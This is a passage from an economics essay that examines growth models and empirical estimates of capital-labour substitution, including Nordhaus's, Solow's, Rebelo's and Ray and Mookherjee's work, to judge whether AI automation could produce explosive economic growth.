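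New goods push the estimate the other way. They have no earlier price to compare with, and their share rises from zero as people adopt them, even if the price stays the same. The internet's implied elasticity of 5.6 reflects this adoption, and the early growth of spending on AI probably does too. Statisticians also tend to add new products late, after the steepest price falls. According to Nordhaus, the economist Jerry Hausman estimated that the late inclusion of mobile phones biased the figures for US telecommunications by about 2 points a year for a decade. That error would change the growth of total consumption by only 0.05 points, but it could badly distort an elasticity for telecommunications alone.

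## Checking whether capital can replace labour in production

Firms, unlike households, can use machines to make more machines. In Nordhaus's model of production, this feedback makes growth accelerate if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one.

### Output from machines and everything else

The model has two inputs. One is information capital, K, whose productivity A rises at a constant rate h. The other is L, which grows slowly or not at all. Nordhaus calls it labour but puts every other input into it too, including energy and natural resources. Output is Y = F(AK, L), and people can either consume it or turn it into new capital. If they invest a constant fraction s of output, and a fraction δ of the capital stock wears out each year, then

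dK/dt = sY − δK

Dividing by K gives capital's growth rate, sY/K − δ. Effective capital, AK, grows faster than this by h, because machines also get better. Weighting each input's growth by its share of income, with α for capital's share and n for the growth rate of labour, gives

growth of output = α × (h + sY/K − δ) + (1 − α) × n

What happens next depends on how α changes as effective capital outgrows labour.

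If the factor elasticity is below one, α falls towards zero and output growth falls towards n. Output per worker stops growing, even though machines keep improving at rate h forever.

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is exactly one, capital's share of income, α, is constant. Capital and output end up growing at the same rate, n + αh/(1 − α), where n is the growth rate of the workforce and h is the rate of progress. With a capital share of 35%, progress of 10% a year and a constant workforce, both grow 5.4% a year.

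If the elasticity is above one, α rises towards 1 and labour drops out of the formula. Output becomes proportional to effective capital, Y = cAK, where c is a constant. Output per machine is then cA, which rises at the rate h, and

growth of output = h + s × cA − δ

Ignoring depreciation, this is how an economy grows when machines do all the work. If h is 10%, the middle term doubles every seven years and soon dwarfs the other two. The savings rate stays constant and, as Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out, so does the rate of innovation. Growth accelerates because, over time, the same investment buys machines that produce more, and part of what they produce is more machines.

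Output is still finite at every date, so this is a Type I explosion. Once labour has dropped out, the capital stock after t years is

K₀ × exp[(s × cA₀/h) × (e^(ht) − 1) − δt]

where K₀ and A₀ are the starting values. This is an exponential inside an exponential, which rises extremely fast but never reaches infinity. Growth also passes the 20% threshold on the way.

### Nordhaus's simulation

Nordhaus simulated an economy with constant labour, technological progress of 10% a year and an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 1.25. Published estimates of this elasticity fall on both sides of one, so 1.25 is possible but far from established. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. After about 70 years, growth exceeds 200% a year, the top of his chart. Wages accelerate too, and by year 80 they are growing by 200% a year.

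Progress of 10% a year for 70 years makes each machine about 800 times as productive. That rate would be extraordinary for vehicles or factory equipment, but it is slow for computing, where Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. He notes that if effective capital grows more slowly, but still faster than labour, the result is the same but takes much longer.

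### Why the starting size matters

With an elasticity of 1.25, the exponent ρ in the CES function is 0.2. The ratio of capital's share to labour's share therefore grows one fifth as fast as effective capital per worker. If effective capital per worker grows by 15% a year, with 10 points from better machines and 5 from more machines, the ratio grows by 3% a year.

For the capital share to rise from 30% to 80%, the odds must rise from 3/7 to 4, a 9.3-fold increase, which takes ln(9.3)/0.03, or about 74 years. Starting from 5%, the odds must rise 76-fold, which takes about 144 years.

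Any acceleration beyond 15% would shorten both waits, but an economy that starts with a small capital share accelerates late. With a constant workforce, output grows by 15% times capital's share. Because investment is a fixed fraction of output, the machine stock's growth speeds up only when output grows faster than the stock, which means faster than 5%. That requires a capital share above one third, and below that the stock's growth slows. Solved year by year, ignoring wear and tear, the model gives a shorter wait of about 62 years from a starting share of 30%. From a starting share of 5%, the wait is still about 150 years, because the early slowdown cancels the later acceleration.

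The starting share in a forecast should be the income share of the same type of capital whose progress the forecast assumes. Capital as a whole receives about 35% of US private-business income, but it can't be improving by 10% a year. If it were, the economy would be growing by around 5% a year even with an elasticity of one, and it actually grows by about 2% per person. Progress of 10% is plausible for information capital, but Jones and Tonetti put the share of computers at only 3%. A forecast that combines the income share of all capital with the rate of progress of computers will therefore date the singularity too early. The singularity could still come sooner than these figures suggest if AI brought fast progress to other machines, or if investors put a growing fraction of output into information capital.

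### Why an elasticity above one is not enough

Suppose that machines stop improving, so that growth has to come from building more of them. When the elasticity is above one, labour no longer caps output. But each additional machine still adds less output than the one before, and the economy may reach a point where all its investment goes to replacing worn-out machines.

Let a be capital's share at the start, and Y₀/K₀ the output per unit of capital at the start. As capital piles up beside a constant workforce, the CES function implies that output per unit of capital falls towards (Y₀/K₀) × a^(σ/(σ−1)). Growth lasts only if saving out of that minimum exceeds wear and tear:

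s × (Y₀/K₀) × a^(σ/(σ−1)) > δ

Solow (1956), in *The Theory of Economic Growth*, derived such a condition for an elasticity of 2. If the economy saves enough, output per head rises indefinitely; otherwise it settles at a fixed level. Solow ignored depreciation, so saving only has to make capital grow faster than the labour force. De La Grandville (2007), in *The 1956 contribution to economic growth theory by Robert Solow*, gives a formula for the lowest elasticity that allows permanent growth. More saving lowers this minimum, and faster growth of the labour force raises it. Growiec and Prettner also note that the required elasticity may be anywhere above one, so perfect substitution is not necessary.

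Consider an economy with an elasticity of substitution of 2, a capital share of 35% and a capital stock worth three years of output. It saves 25% of output, and 5% of its capital wears out each year. At first, investment equals 8.3% of the capital stock (25% divided by three), so the stock grows. But if capital kept accumulating, output per unit of capital would fall towards 0.35²/3, or 0.041, and investment would fall towards a quarter of that, about 1% of the capital stock, which is less than the 5% that wears out. Growth therefore stops, when output is 41% above its starting level. With an elasticity of one it would stop at 32%, so doubling the elasticity makes little difference.

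Better machines can allow this economy to sustain growth through accumulation alone, because the minimum output per unit of capital rises in proportion to A. The table shows how much machines must improve for this to happen, with the other numbers unchanged.

| Factor elasticity | Investment as a share of capital, in the limit | Required rise in machine productivity | Years at 10% progress |
|---|---|---|---|
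| 1.25 | 0.04% | 114-fold | 47 |
| 2 | 1.0% | 4.9-fold | 16 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 2.2-fold | 8 |
| Infinite | 2.9% | 1.7-fold | 5 |

In Nordhaus's model A rises forever, so the economy always meets the condition eventually. A high elasticity is not enough to predict a singularity unless the economy also meets that condition. The condition is stricter for an economy that already grows because its workers become more productive. In an earlier version of their survey, Trammell and Korinek show that a rise in the elasticity speeds up such an economy only if accumulating machines would make it grow faster than it already does.

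### Machines that can do any job

The extreme case is perfect substitution, in which the factor elasticity is infinite:

Y = AK + BL

where B is the productivity of a worker. In the 2025 revision of their survey, Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. As machines multiply, the labour term becomes negligible and output grows at sA − δ. With saving of 25% and wear and tear of 5%, growth is zero if a machine builds a fifth of a machine per year, 5% if it builds two fifths, and 20% if it builds a whole one. If A itself keeps rising, so does the growth rate, as in Nordhaus's model.

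Nordhaus uses aircraft to illustrate the difference between helping workers and replacing them. Reducing the crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one pilot to none, as with a drone, means pilots no longer limit output.

Capital can become a perfect substitute for labour without any new invention. Suppose engineers already know how to build a robot that can do any job, but running it costs more than a worker's wage. Firms then don't build the robot, and use machines only to equip workers. As capital accumulates, wages rise, and eventually the robot becomes cheaper than a worker. From then on, firms can expand their workforce by building robots. Trammell and Korinek describe a model of this kind by the economist Robin Hanson, in which the cost of effective capital halves every two years. Output grows by 4.3% a year before robots become profitable and by 45% a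 year afterwards.

This weakens the case for forecasting from past elasticities, because data from before the switch would show machines and workers as poor substitutes, however close the switch was. *Data-Driven Automation* has a similar implication through a different mechanism. Machines and workers are perfect substitutes within each task, and data eventually make machines productive enough for this substitutability to dominate, so the model's blow-up does not require a task elasticity above one. A low elasticity today is therefore evidence against a singularity under present technology, but it doesn't rule one out later.

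### Could people simply save less?

All of these results assume that people invest a steady fraction of output. If they responded to growing wealth by consuming nearly everything, the feedback from output to machines would weaken.

Income may shift between people who save at different rates, which could raise or lower overall saving. Wage earners currently save a smaller fraction of their income than people who live mainly from capital, so a growing capital share could raise saving. But Trammell and Korinek also cite models in which retirees own most of the capital and are impatient to spend it.

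Their main argument concerns the return on saving. Under perfect substitution, a unit of output invested in machines earns A a year, so competition pushes the interest rate to A as well. (This ignores wear and tear.) A household that plans ahead will then choose a path on which

growth of consumption = (A − discount rate)/η

The discount rate measures impatience, and η measures how strongly people dislike having less now and more later. With a discount rate of 2% and η at 2, planned consumption grows by 4% a year when A is 10%, by 9% when A is 20%, and by 19% when A is 40%. Consumption can accelerate like this only if output does too, so households must keep investing enough for output to accelerate. More impatience lowers the growth rate at every date but does not stop it from rising. The acceleration fails only if η rises towards infinity fast enough as people get richer.

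That is a strong reason not to count on falling saving to slow growth, though it assumes that investors keep their returns, which taxes or expropriation could prevent. Nordhaus remarks in his draft that the return on capital falls to zero as growth accelerates, but his equations imply the opposite, since output per machine rises at the rate h.

### Inputs that machines can't replace

Nordhaus counts everything except information capital as labour, so his condition requires that machines be able to make up for scarce land, energy and minerals as well as do human jobs. If some fixed resource is a gross complement to everything else, it will eventually limit output even when no work requires a human.

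Trammell and Korinek consider such a hard limit unlikely in the foreseeable future. Natural resources receive less than 5% of income, and that share is not clearly rising. Humanity's energy use is also less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy reaching the Earth. They expect some drag on growth, which they model with an elasticity of substitution of one between land and the other inputs. Growth then settles at the rate of general technical progress divided by land's share. With a land share of 5% and progress of 1% a year, output grows by 20% a year, which is Nordhaus's threshold. Without automation, and with capital's share at a third, the same progress would produce growth of 1.5% a year.

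### What happens to wages

In the two-input model, wages rise even when machines can replace workers, as long as substitution is less than perfect, because more machines still make each worker a little more productive. If the workforce is constant and only machines improve, the CES function makes the wage proportional to Y^(1/σ), so wages grow at 1/σ times the growth rate of output. In Nordhaus's simulation, the elasticity σ is 1.25, so wages grow 80% as fast as output. The table shows an economy whose output rises a hundredfold, starting from a labour share of 65%.

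| Factor elasticity | Wages, as a multiple of their start | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 40 | 26% |
| 2 | 10 | 6.5% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.6% |
| Infinite | 1 | 0.65% |

Workers in the first three rows become richer while receiving a shrinking share of total income, so a falling labour share is not evidence of falling wages. As that share falls, living standards depend increasingly on who owns the machines.

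Adding a third input can reverse the result. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) separates AI from physical capital such as buildings and equipment, which has a share of about one third. More AI makes workers more productive, but it also leaves less physical capital for each unit of AI and labour. With an elasticity of 2 between AI and labour, wages rise only if the elasticity between physical capital and the combination of the two is above about 0.67. This threshold is physical capital's share times the elasticity between AI and labour, so it rises as AI gets better at replacing workers, reaching about 1.7 at an elasticity of 5. Fixed land has a similar effect. In Trammell and Korinek's version with a land share of 5%, wages rise only if the factor elasticity is below 20.

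Wages can also fall because investors move capital from workers' equipment into robots. In another of Trammell and Korinek's models, investors can put their money into robots that work alone or into equipment for people. When robots improve, investors shift capital to them until both uses earn the same return, which leaves workers with less equipment. If equipment earns a third of income in the sector that employs people, wages rise only if technology in that sector improves more than half as fast as the robots do.

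An average wage also does not show differences between workers. Nordhaus considers an economy in which machines are perfect substitutes for unskilled workers but imperfect substitutes for skilled ones. Skilled wages rise rapidly, while unskilled wages fall along with the price of machines. As a precedent, he cites the nineteenth-century "lightning calculators", people who could add several columns of figures at once and were in great demand until calculating machines arrived. He adds that the pattern could be reversed if computers replaced doctors and teachers but not manual workers. Professionals would then move into manual jobs, and wages would become more equal.

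## Estimating how easily capital replaces labour

Growth in Nordhaus's model accelerates if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one and stagnates if it is below one. Economists cannot observe this elasticity directly, so they infer it from how capital, labour and their incomes moved in the past. The best-known estimates run from about 0.3 to 1.25.

### Why the same data fit different elasticities

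In the CES function, the ratio of capital's share to labour's share equals (AK/BL)^ρ. Statisticians can measure the shares, the capital stock K and the hours of labour L, but they can't separately measure A and B, the productivity of capital and of labour. This leaves two unknowns in the equation, the elasticity (which determines ρ) and the bias of technical change (the growth of A relative to B).

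Suppose capital per worker doubles over 50 years while capital's share of income rises from 35% to 40%, so the ratio of capital's share to labour's rises by 24%. If capital's and labour's productivity grew at the same rate, the extra capital accounts for the whole rise, so 2^ρ = 1.24 and the elasticity is about 1.45. But an elasticity of 0.5 fits the same figures if labour's productivity grew 1.8 percentage points a year faster than capital's. In that case, effective capital became scarcer relative to effective labour, and when the elasticity is below one, the scarcer factor's share rises.

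A gap of that size is plausible. Assuming a low elasticity, Jones and Tonetti calculate that labour-augmenting productivity in US private business grew by 2.3% a year between 1950 and 2023, while capital-augmenting productivity fell by 1.0% a year. They interpret the fall as a sign of automation, which spreads a given amount of capital over more tasks.

*The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* (Grossman and Oberfield, 2022) traces the problem to a theorem by Peter Diamond and Daniel McFadden, which shows that economists cannot separate the elasticity from the bias using smooth data over time. They have the same trouble with demand curves, because a change in price and quantity may come from a shift in supply, demand or both. To solve this problem, they need a change in wages or machine prices that is unrelated to changes in technology. Such changes are hard to find for a whole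 economy.

### Nordhaus's estimates with and without a trend

Nordhaus estimated the elasticity for US non-farm business by comparing factor shares with capital per worker. In one version, he assumed no bias in technical change, so he attributed every lasting change in the shares to substitution. In the other, he added a time trend, which allows labour's productivity to grow faster or slower than capital's by a constant amount each year.

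| Period | Elasticity without a trend | Elasticity with a trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–2014 | 1.08 | 0.66 |
| 1948–1965 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| 1965–2014 | 1.19 | 0.83 |

Over the full period, adding a trend moves the estimate from above one to below one. When Nordhaus corrects for errors that persist from one year to the next, these estimates become 1.12 and 0.75, and neither is statistically distinguishable from one.

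The difference greatly affects forecasts. If effective capital per worker grows by 15% a year, as in the earlier example, capital's share would take about 200 years to rise from 30% to 80% with an elasticity of 1.08, compared with 74 years at 1.25. With an elasticity of 0.66, it would fall from 30% to 15% in about 12 years.

Neither version is clearly better. Leaving out the trend assumes there was no bias, and Grossman and Oberfield point out that including one merely assumes a particular path for it. The trend may also absorb the slow movements in wages and machine prices, so that the estimate reflects only temporary ones. Firms respond less to temporary changes than to permanent ones, which would make the estimate too low. But this can't explain every low figure, because Grossman and Oberfield cite work by Chirinko and Mallick that used only slow movements and still found an industry-level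 elasticity of about 0.4.

The trend also complicates forecasts about AI. If automation raises B relative to A, as Jones and Tonetti think, the trend includes the past spread of machines into new tasks. The 0.66 estimate would then measure how easily firms substitute capital for labour while automation continues at its usual pace. If AI sped up automation, the trend itself would change, and the estimate is not evidence for or against such a change.

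### Evidence from surveys, countries and industries

Most other estimates are below one. Rognlie (2015), in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, counts the results in Robert Chirinko's 2008 survey. The table also includes a comparison of countries by Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, a study of US manufacturing by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, a meta-analysis by Gechert and co-authors, and Young's study of US industries. Jones and Tonetti cite the last two in support of a low elasticity.

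| Study | Method | Factor elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Chirinko (2008) | Survey of 31 earlier sources | Below one in 26, above one in 5 |
| Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014) | Long-run changes in factor shares and investment prices across countries | About 1.25 |
| Oberfield and Raval (2021) | Plant-level estimates, added up to whole industries | 0.5–0.7 |
| Gechert and co-authors (2022) | Statistical pooling of published estimates | 0.3 on average |
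| Young (2025) | Production function with capital, labour and intermediate inputs | 0.4–0.5 |

The large number of low estimates is weaker evidence than it seems. The survey and the meta-analysis both pool older work, and according to Grossman and Oberfield the most common method is to fit a time trend to data for a whole economy. If the trend makes estimates too low, pooling many of them does not correct the error.

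Karabarbounis and Neiman avoid the trend by comparing countries in which the price of investment goods fell by different amounts. But they still have to assume that no bias in technical change distorts the comparison. Grossman and Oberfield object that many explanations for labour's falling share involve such a bias. They also cite Glover and Short, who used similar methods but selected the data differently or allowed for changes in interest rates, and found an elasticity slightly below one. Education could also push the estimate up. If cheaper capital leads more people to acquire skills that make machines more useful, capital's share rises, and in a regression that leaves out skills, the rise looks like substitution.

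Rognlie raises a more basic doubt about any estimate that relies on capital's share of income. In US corporate data since 1948, changes in that share came mostly from profits above the normal return on equipment, buildings and land. If firms gain market power, capital's share can rise even when machines haven't replaced any workers.

### Why an economy substitutes more easily than its factories

The best way to find wage changes unrelated to technology is to look at individual places. Raval studied factories in areas where wages changed for such reasons, for example because the area became a more attractive place to live. He found an elasticity of 0.3 to 0.5 for individual factories, lower than the 0.5 to 0.7 for whole industries.

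The industry figure is higher because customers respond too. When wages rise, a factory that relies heavily on workers has to raise its prices more than an automated competitor. It loses customers, and the industry as a whole uses more capital per worker, even if neither factory changes how it works. In the simplest version of Oberfield and Raval's method,

industry elasticity = (1 − χ) × factory elasticity + χ × demand elasticity

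The demand elasticity is the percentage of sales a factory loses when it raises its price by 1%. The weight χ measures how much factories' capital shares differ. It equals the cost-weighted variance of those shares divided by a(1 − a), where a is the average capital share.

Suppose half of an industry's costs come from factories with a capital share of 25% and half from factories with a share of 45%. The average share is 35%, the variance is 0.01, and χ is 0.01/(0.35 × 0.65), or about 0.044. With a factory elasticity of 0.4 and a demand elasticity of 4, the industry's elasticity is 0.56. If the two capital shares were 5% and 65% instead, the industry's elasticity would be 1.8, so uneven automation could raise an industry's elasticity above one even if no single factory became more flexible.

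The same thing happens between industries, as buyers switch to products that need less labour. Capital therefore replaces labour more easily across the whole economy than within a single factory, so an estimate made at one level is inaccurate for predictions at the other.

### Information capital and AI

An average over all capital may hide large differences between types. Rognlie cites a study that found an elasticity of 0.93 for equipment but only 0.28 for structures, and notes that estimates for computers in Chirinko's survey go as high as 1.58.

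Nordhaus calculated separate elasticities for information capital using the same logic as he did for consumer goods. He compared changes in the price of each type with changes in its share of the value of all private capital.

| Type of capital | 1965–1989 | 1989–2000 | 2000–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-processing equipment | 1.70 | 1.03 | 0.71 |
| – of which computers | 1.33 | 1.05 | 0.60 |
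| – of which communication equipment | 2.05 | 1.08 | 0.60 |
| Software | 2.65 | 3.64 | 1.25 |

The estimated elasticity of substitution for information-processing equipment from 1929 to 2015 is 1.57. Nordhaus concludes that substitution has been elastic in the long run, but perhaps not for hardware since 2000.

These figures are weak support for a singularity, even where they are above one. They measure how one type of capital grew relative to other capital, such as buildings and vehicles, not how it replaced workers. Part of the early growth also came from first-time buyers, as it did with households and the internet. The method can give absurd results, such as an elasticity of 387 for research and development between 1989 and 2000. Nordhaus cites one major study of substitution between information capital and other inputs, by Dewan and Min (1997). It found an elasticity slightly above one,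 but the difference from one was not statistically significant.

*AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Luduvice and Pinheiro, 2026) estimates an elasticity of 0.89 between AI and a combination of highly skilled workers and equipment. AI receives about 2.4% of the income of the whole group, meaning AI, these workers and equipment together. At this elasticity, a hundredfold increase in AI relative to the skilled workers and equipment would reduce AI's share to about 1.4%. However, the elasticity between the whole group and low-skilled labour is 2.7, so the model does not imply that AI complements every kind of worker.

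The estimate of 0.89 stays below one when Luduvice and Pinheiro repeatedly resample their data. But they measure AI capital by investment in computers and peripherals, because direct data on AI hardware cover too few years. The estimate may therefore reflect servers more than the capabilities of the recent AI models that run on them.

Better data may not settle the question soon. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is Software Eating the World?* that many firms get AI through cloud subscriptions, which national accounts treat as a running cost rather than capital. Official price indexes miss much of the improvement in AI. A few leading developers make most of the investment, so an estimate for the whole economy would mainly reflect those developers. Firms also have to reorganise before AI becomes productive, so the early response is smaller than the eventual one. Even with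 perfect accounts, data on total inputs would not separate how easily AI replaces workers within a task from how easily one task replaces another.

### The argument over Piketty

Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014) predicted that capital would grow faster than income and receive a rising share of it. This requires an elasticity above one. Rognlie showed that the elasticity must be measured net of depreciation, which always makes it lower than the gross elasticity most studies estimate.

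The reason is that depreciation does not shrink when returns do. Suppose machines earn 10% of their value a year and lose 5% to wear and tear, leaving a net return of 5%. If more machines push the gross return down to 8%, the net return falls to 3%. The gross return has fallen by 20%, but the net return has fallen by 40%. Rognlie derives the general rule:

net elasticity = gross elasticity × (net capital share / gross capital share)

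For the US private economy in 2013, excluding land and pure profits, capital's net share of income was 25.6% and its gross share was 34.5%, so the net elasticity was about 0.74 times the gross one. Piketty's prediction therefore holds only if the gross elasticity is above 1.35. Even Karabarbounis and Neiman's estimate of 1.25 is too low, since it converts to a net elasticity of 0.93. Five of the 31 sources in Chirinko's survey have a gross elasticity above one, but only two have a net elasticity above one.

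This is strong evidence against Piketty's account of the past, but it does not apply directly to claims about growth. Nordhaus's condition uses the gross elasticity, because his model subtracts depreciation separately. The net elasticity affects who receives the income left after firms replace worn-out machines. A gross elasticity of 1.2 would meet Nordhaus's condition even though it would contradict Piketty's account.

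### Whether AI will change the elasticity

Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel revived this argument in an essay about capital in the 22nd century. They think Piketty was wrong about the past but that AI will make him right about the future. In their view, once robots can do enough of what workers do, capital will replace labour easily and labour's share of income will fall to zero.

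The economist Brian Albrecht replied in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026). He finds it plausible that AI will make substitution easy, so the two sides mainly disagree about what happens if the elasticity rises above one, not about whether past estimates will still hold. Albrecht argues that capital's share might climb to 70% or 80% and then stop. For the share to approach 100% while workers still earn something, capital must keep growing without bound. That requires each extra machine to earn more than depreciation plus the return savers demand, no matter how many machines already exist.

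Albrecht adds that AI raises the return a machine must earn, because fast progress makes hardware obsolete. If the latest AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% return, a machine has to earn 33% of its price every year.

Albrecht is right that an elasticity above one is not enough, as Solow's condition also shows. The point about obsolescence is weaker, because hardware becomes obsolete when better or cheaper hardware replaces it. Suppose a machine costs $100 and the price of an equivalent one falls by 25% a year. An investor needs about $33 in first-year rent. Five years later, an equivalent machine costs $24 and needs to earn only $8. With an elasticity above one, the output from an extra machine never falls below a positive minimum, so the required rent eventually drops below that minimum if progress continues. If progress stops, obsolescence stops too. Obsolescence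 can therefore delay accumulation but not end it. A shortage of land or energy, which Albrecht also mentions, would be a more serious obstacle.

### Inferring substitutability from remote work

Matthew Barnett tried to measure substitutability for the kind of work AI is likely to do first. In a 2025 newsletter for the research group Epoch AI, he asked what would happen if AI could do everything that people can do from home. He used an AI model to classify the tasks in a US government database of occupations, and counted 34% of them as remote. He then looked for the elasticity of substitution between remote and in-person work, which plays the same role as the elasticity between capital and labour if AI can supply unlimited remote work.

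Barnett's main evidence is the COVID-19 pandemic. In early 2020 about a third of US workers switched to working from home, and GDP fell by about 9%. He argues that GDP should have fallen much more if remote work were a poor substitute for in-person work. Fitting a CES function to US data since 2008 gives an elasticity of 12.9, which Barnett considers very unreliable. He uses a range of 0.5 to 10, where 0.5 is a common assumption for food and other goods.

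The range of elasticities is so wide that it hardly narrows the forecast. If AI multiplies remote work by a hundred, the CES function gives a 31-fold rise in output at an elasticity of 10. At 0.5, output rises only 1.5-fold, or 1.9-fold if half of the displaced workers move to in-person jobs. Barnett considers the high end more likely.

The pandemic is poor evidence that remote work can easily replace in-person work. An accountant who moves from an office to a kitchen table still does accounting. The switch showed that many tasks don't depend on where people do them, but not that more accounting can make up for less bricklaying. The tasks that moved online were also the ones best suited to it, and government support propped up spending. Barnett acknowledges that the share of remote tasks may be higher than 34%, and replies that AI could then automate more of the economy. That is true, but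 it does not justify the high forecasts. If 60% of tasks were remote and the elasticity were 0.5, unlimited remote work would multiply output by at most 2.5 before any workers changed jobs.

Even a correct estimate might not hold for such a large change. Suppose a unit of accounting takes 45 minutes of remote work and 15 minutes of in-person work, a unit of bricklaying takes the reverse, and buyers are equally happy with either. With 50 hours of each kind of work, the economy produces 100 units. Each extra hour of remote work adds one unit, as production shifts from bricklaying to accounting, so remote work looks like a perfect substitute for in-person work. But once there are 150 hours of remote work, bricklaying has disappeared and accounting uses every in-person hour, so more remote work cannot raise output above 200 units. Data from before that point would not reveal this limit.

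### What a historical estimate can settle

Historical estimates are most useful for judging forecasts that growth will accelerate merely because firms will buy more of today's machines. The low estimates are a good reason to doubt such forecasts. A forecaster would have to explain why, for example, the factories Oberfield and Raval studied are a bad guide.

Estimates of how easily capital replaces labour are much less useful as evidence against a forecast that machines will take over tasks only people can do today, because past data may show no sign of such a switch, as in Hanson's model of robots. The forecast still needs other evidence, such as firms using AI to do whole jobs for less than a worker's wage.

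An estimate above one doesn't establish a singularity either. It may be above one only because it ignores biased technical change, or it may measure how easily computers replace buildings rather than workers. An elasticity between researchers and computing power measures something different again. Even if the estimate has none of these problems, its size matters. At 1.08, Nordhaus's mechanism would take centuries to transform the economy. A singularity within a few decades would require a much higher elasticity, much faster progress, or both.

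## When only the making of machines runs without labour

Most published estimates of the factor elasticity are below one, but one argument for a singularity doesn't depend on a higher value. If machines can make more machines without human labour, capital can multiply even if machines are poor substitutes for nurses or waiters. Economists call such machines self-replicating capital. The industry that makes them could start as a small part of the economy, so this is the best argument that a small sector is enough.

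### A core of capital goods

Rebelo (1990), in *Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth*, showed that an economy can grow forever without technical progress if it has a "core" of capital goods that can be made without any input in fixed supply. Indirect inputs count too, so a robot factory that employs nobody is outside the core if it buys steel from a mill that needs workers.

In Rebelo's basic model, some of the capital makes new capital, and the rest works with a fixed input such as land to make consumer goods:

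growth of capital = A × (fraction of capital that makes capital) − δ

consumption = B × (capital in consumer industries)^α × (fixed input)^(1−α)

Here A is the number of new machines that one machine makes in a year, δ is wear and tear, and B is a constant. Since A does not fall as machines accumulate, capital can keep growing at the same rate. Each 1% of extra capital adds α% to consumption, so consumption grows α times as fast as capital. The amount of land affects the level of consumption but not its growth rate.

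This growth has a constant rate, so it isn't a singularity. It accelerates only if A keeps rising, for example because AI designs better chips. Rebelo's capital also includes human capital, meaning people's skills, so his core relies on educated workers, whom an AI version would have to replace.

A fixed input also discourages saving. Machines multiply faster than consumer goods, so their relative price falls, which lowers the return on buying one. For example, a household might have a discount rate of 2% and an η of 2, and machines might yield 20% a year after wear and tear. If machines alone could make everything, consumption would grow by 9% a year. With the fixed input and an α of one third, Rebelo's formula gives growth of 13.5% for capital and only 4.5% for consumption. Machines then lose 9% of their value each year relative to consumer goods, so investors earn 11% instead of 20%.

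### When robots can build robots

Rebelo assumes that a core exists. Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, work out when robots could form one. In their model, a robot factory combines ordinary machines with tasks that either people or robots can do. The self-replication condition holds if, when ordinary machines are so plentiful that they cost nothing, each unit of robot work in the factory produces more than one unit of new robot work. Robots can then multiply without people.

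In their worked example, machines and tasks have equal weight in the robot factory, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. One unit of robot work does the job of ν units of human work. With unlimited machines, the factory's output approaches twice its task input, or 2ν for each unit of robot work. Robots therefore self-replicate if ν is above one half. For any elasticity σ below one, the condition is

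ν > (1 − a)^(σ/(1−σ))

where a is the weight on machines. With a at one half, ν must exceed 0.74 if the elasticity is 0.3, but only 0.06 if it is 0.8. When the elasticity is one or higher, any positive ν is enough. Self-replication is therefore compatible with the low elasticities that most studies find, even inside the robot factory itself.

Robots that can reproduce may still be too expensive to be worth building. If ν is 0.6 in the example and each period is a year, a fully automated economy's machines earn 4.8% of their price a year, which is less than the 5% lost to wear and tear. If ν is 1, they earn 21%. With the same wear and tear and a household that values next year's consumption 2% less than this year's, growth requires ν above roughly 0.65. Ray and Mookherjee cover this with a separate condition, that at least some households are patient enough to keep investing.

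If both conditions hold, income per person grows without limit, even without technical progress. If ν is one half or less, nobody builds robots, growth stops, and labour keeps half of all income.

Ray and Mookherjee's growth result requires only one type of capital good in an essential sector to meet the self-replication condition, along with all the robots that go directly or indirectly into making it. Their other main result, that labour's share falls to zero, requires much more. Robots must be able to do every task at some cost, and people must not shift their spending towards human work as they get richer. Ray and Mookherjee defend the first assumption by arguing that the technology already exists and only its cost holds it back. That was a bold claim in 2021, and nothing in the model supports it, because the model assumes that such robots are possible.

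### What consumers would gain

Suppose robots can make robots, but consumer goods still need people. Trammell and Korinek distinguish three cases by the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in consumer industries.

If capital and labour are complements in producing consumer goods, labour still limits consumption, however many machines exist. If the elasticity of substitution between them is one, consumption grows at capital's share times the growth rate of capital. For example, if capital's share is one third and capital grows by 20% a year, consumption grows by 6.7% a year. If capital and labour are substitutes, consumption growth rises towards 20% and labour's share falls towards zero.

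The table shows how much these cases differ after 20 years, when capital has grown 38-fold. In every row, consumption growth starts at 6.7%, and the number of workers and their productivity stay constant.

| Factor elasticity in consumer industries | Consumption growth after 20 years | Labour's share of income in consumer industries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 99% |
| 0.8 | 3.3% | 83% |
| 1 | 6.7% | 67% |
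| 1.25 | 10.2% | 49% |
| 2 | 15.1% | 24% |

In the top row, consumption can never exceed 1.5 times its starting level. Trammell and Korinek set the middle row aside because it depends on an elasticity of exactly one. That makes sense for the very long run, but elasticities close to one give similar results for decades. At an elasticity of 0.8, machines alone still add 3.3% a year to consumption after two decades, more than the historical growth rate of US income per person.

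GDP also includes the new machines. Suppose half of all machines make machines. Both halves must earn the same rent, so with an elasticity of one, investment is 25% of output. Investment grows by 20% a year and the other 75% of output by 6.7%, so chain-weighted GDP grows by 10%. With an elasticity of 0.5, GDP growth also starts at 10%, but the rent on machines collapses as they become abundant. After 20 years, machine-making is only 1.3% of output and GDP grows by 0.5% a year, even though the number of machines still grows by 20%.

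So a sector that needs no labour can still shrink as a share of the economy. Its share depends on how much more consumer industries can produce with more machines. This is a serious problem for the claim that self-replication in a small sector is enough for a singularity, because that claim was meant to hold without any assumption about the rest of the economy.

Even in the middle case, a singularity requires very fast growth in machines. Capital would have to grow by 60% a year for consumption to grow by 20% a year, which is Nordhaus's threshold. A would also have to keep rising for consumption growth to rise without bound.

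### Robots that work alone

A new robot sector could also make finished goods itself, competing with the firms that employ people. In Trammell and Korinek's model of this, total output is

Y = A × robots + equipment^α × (BL)^(1−α)

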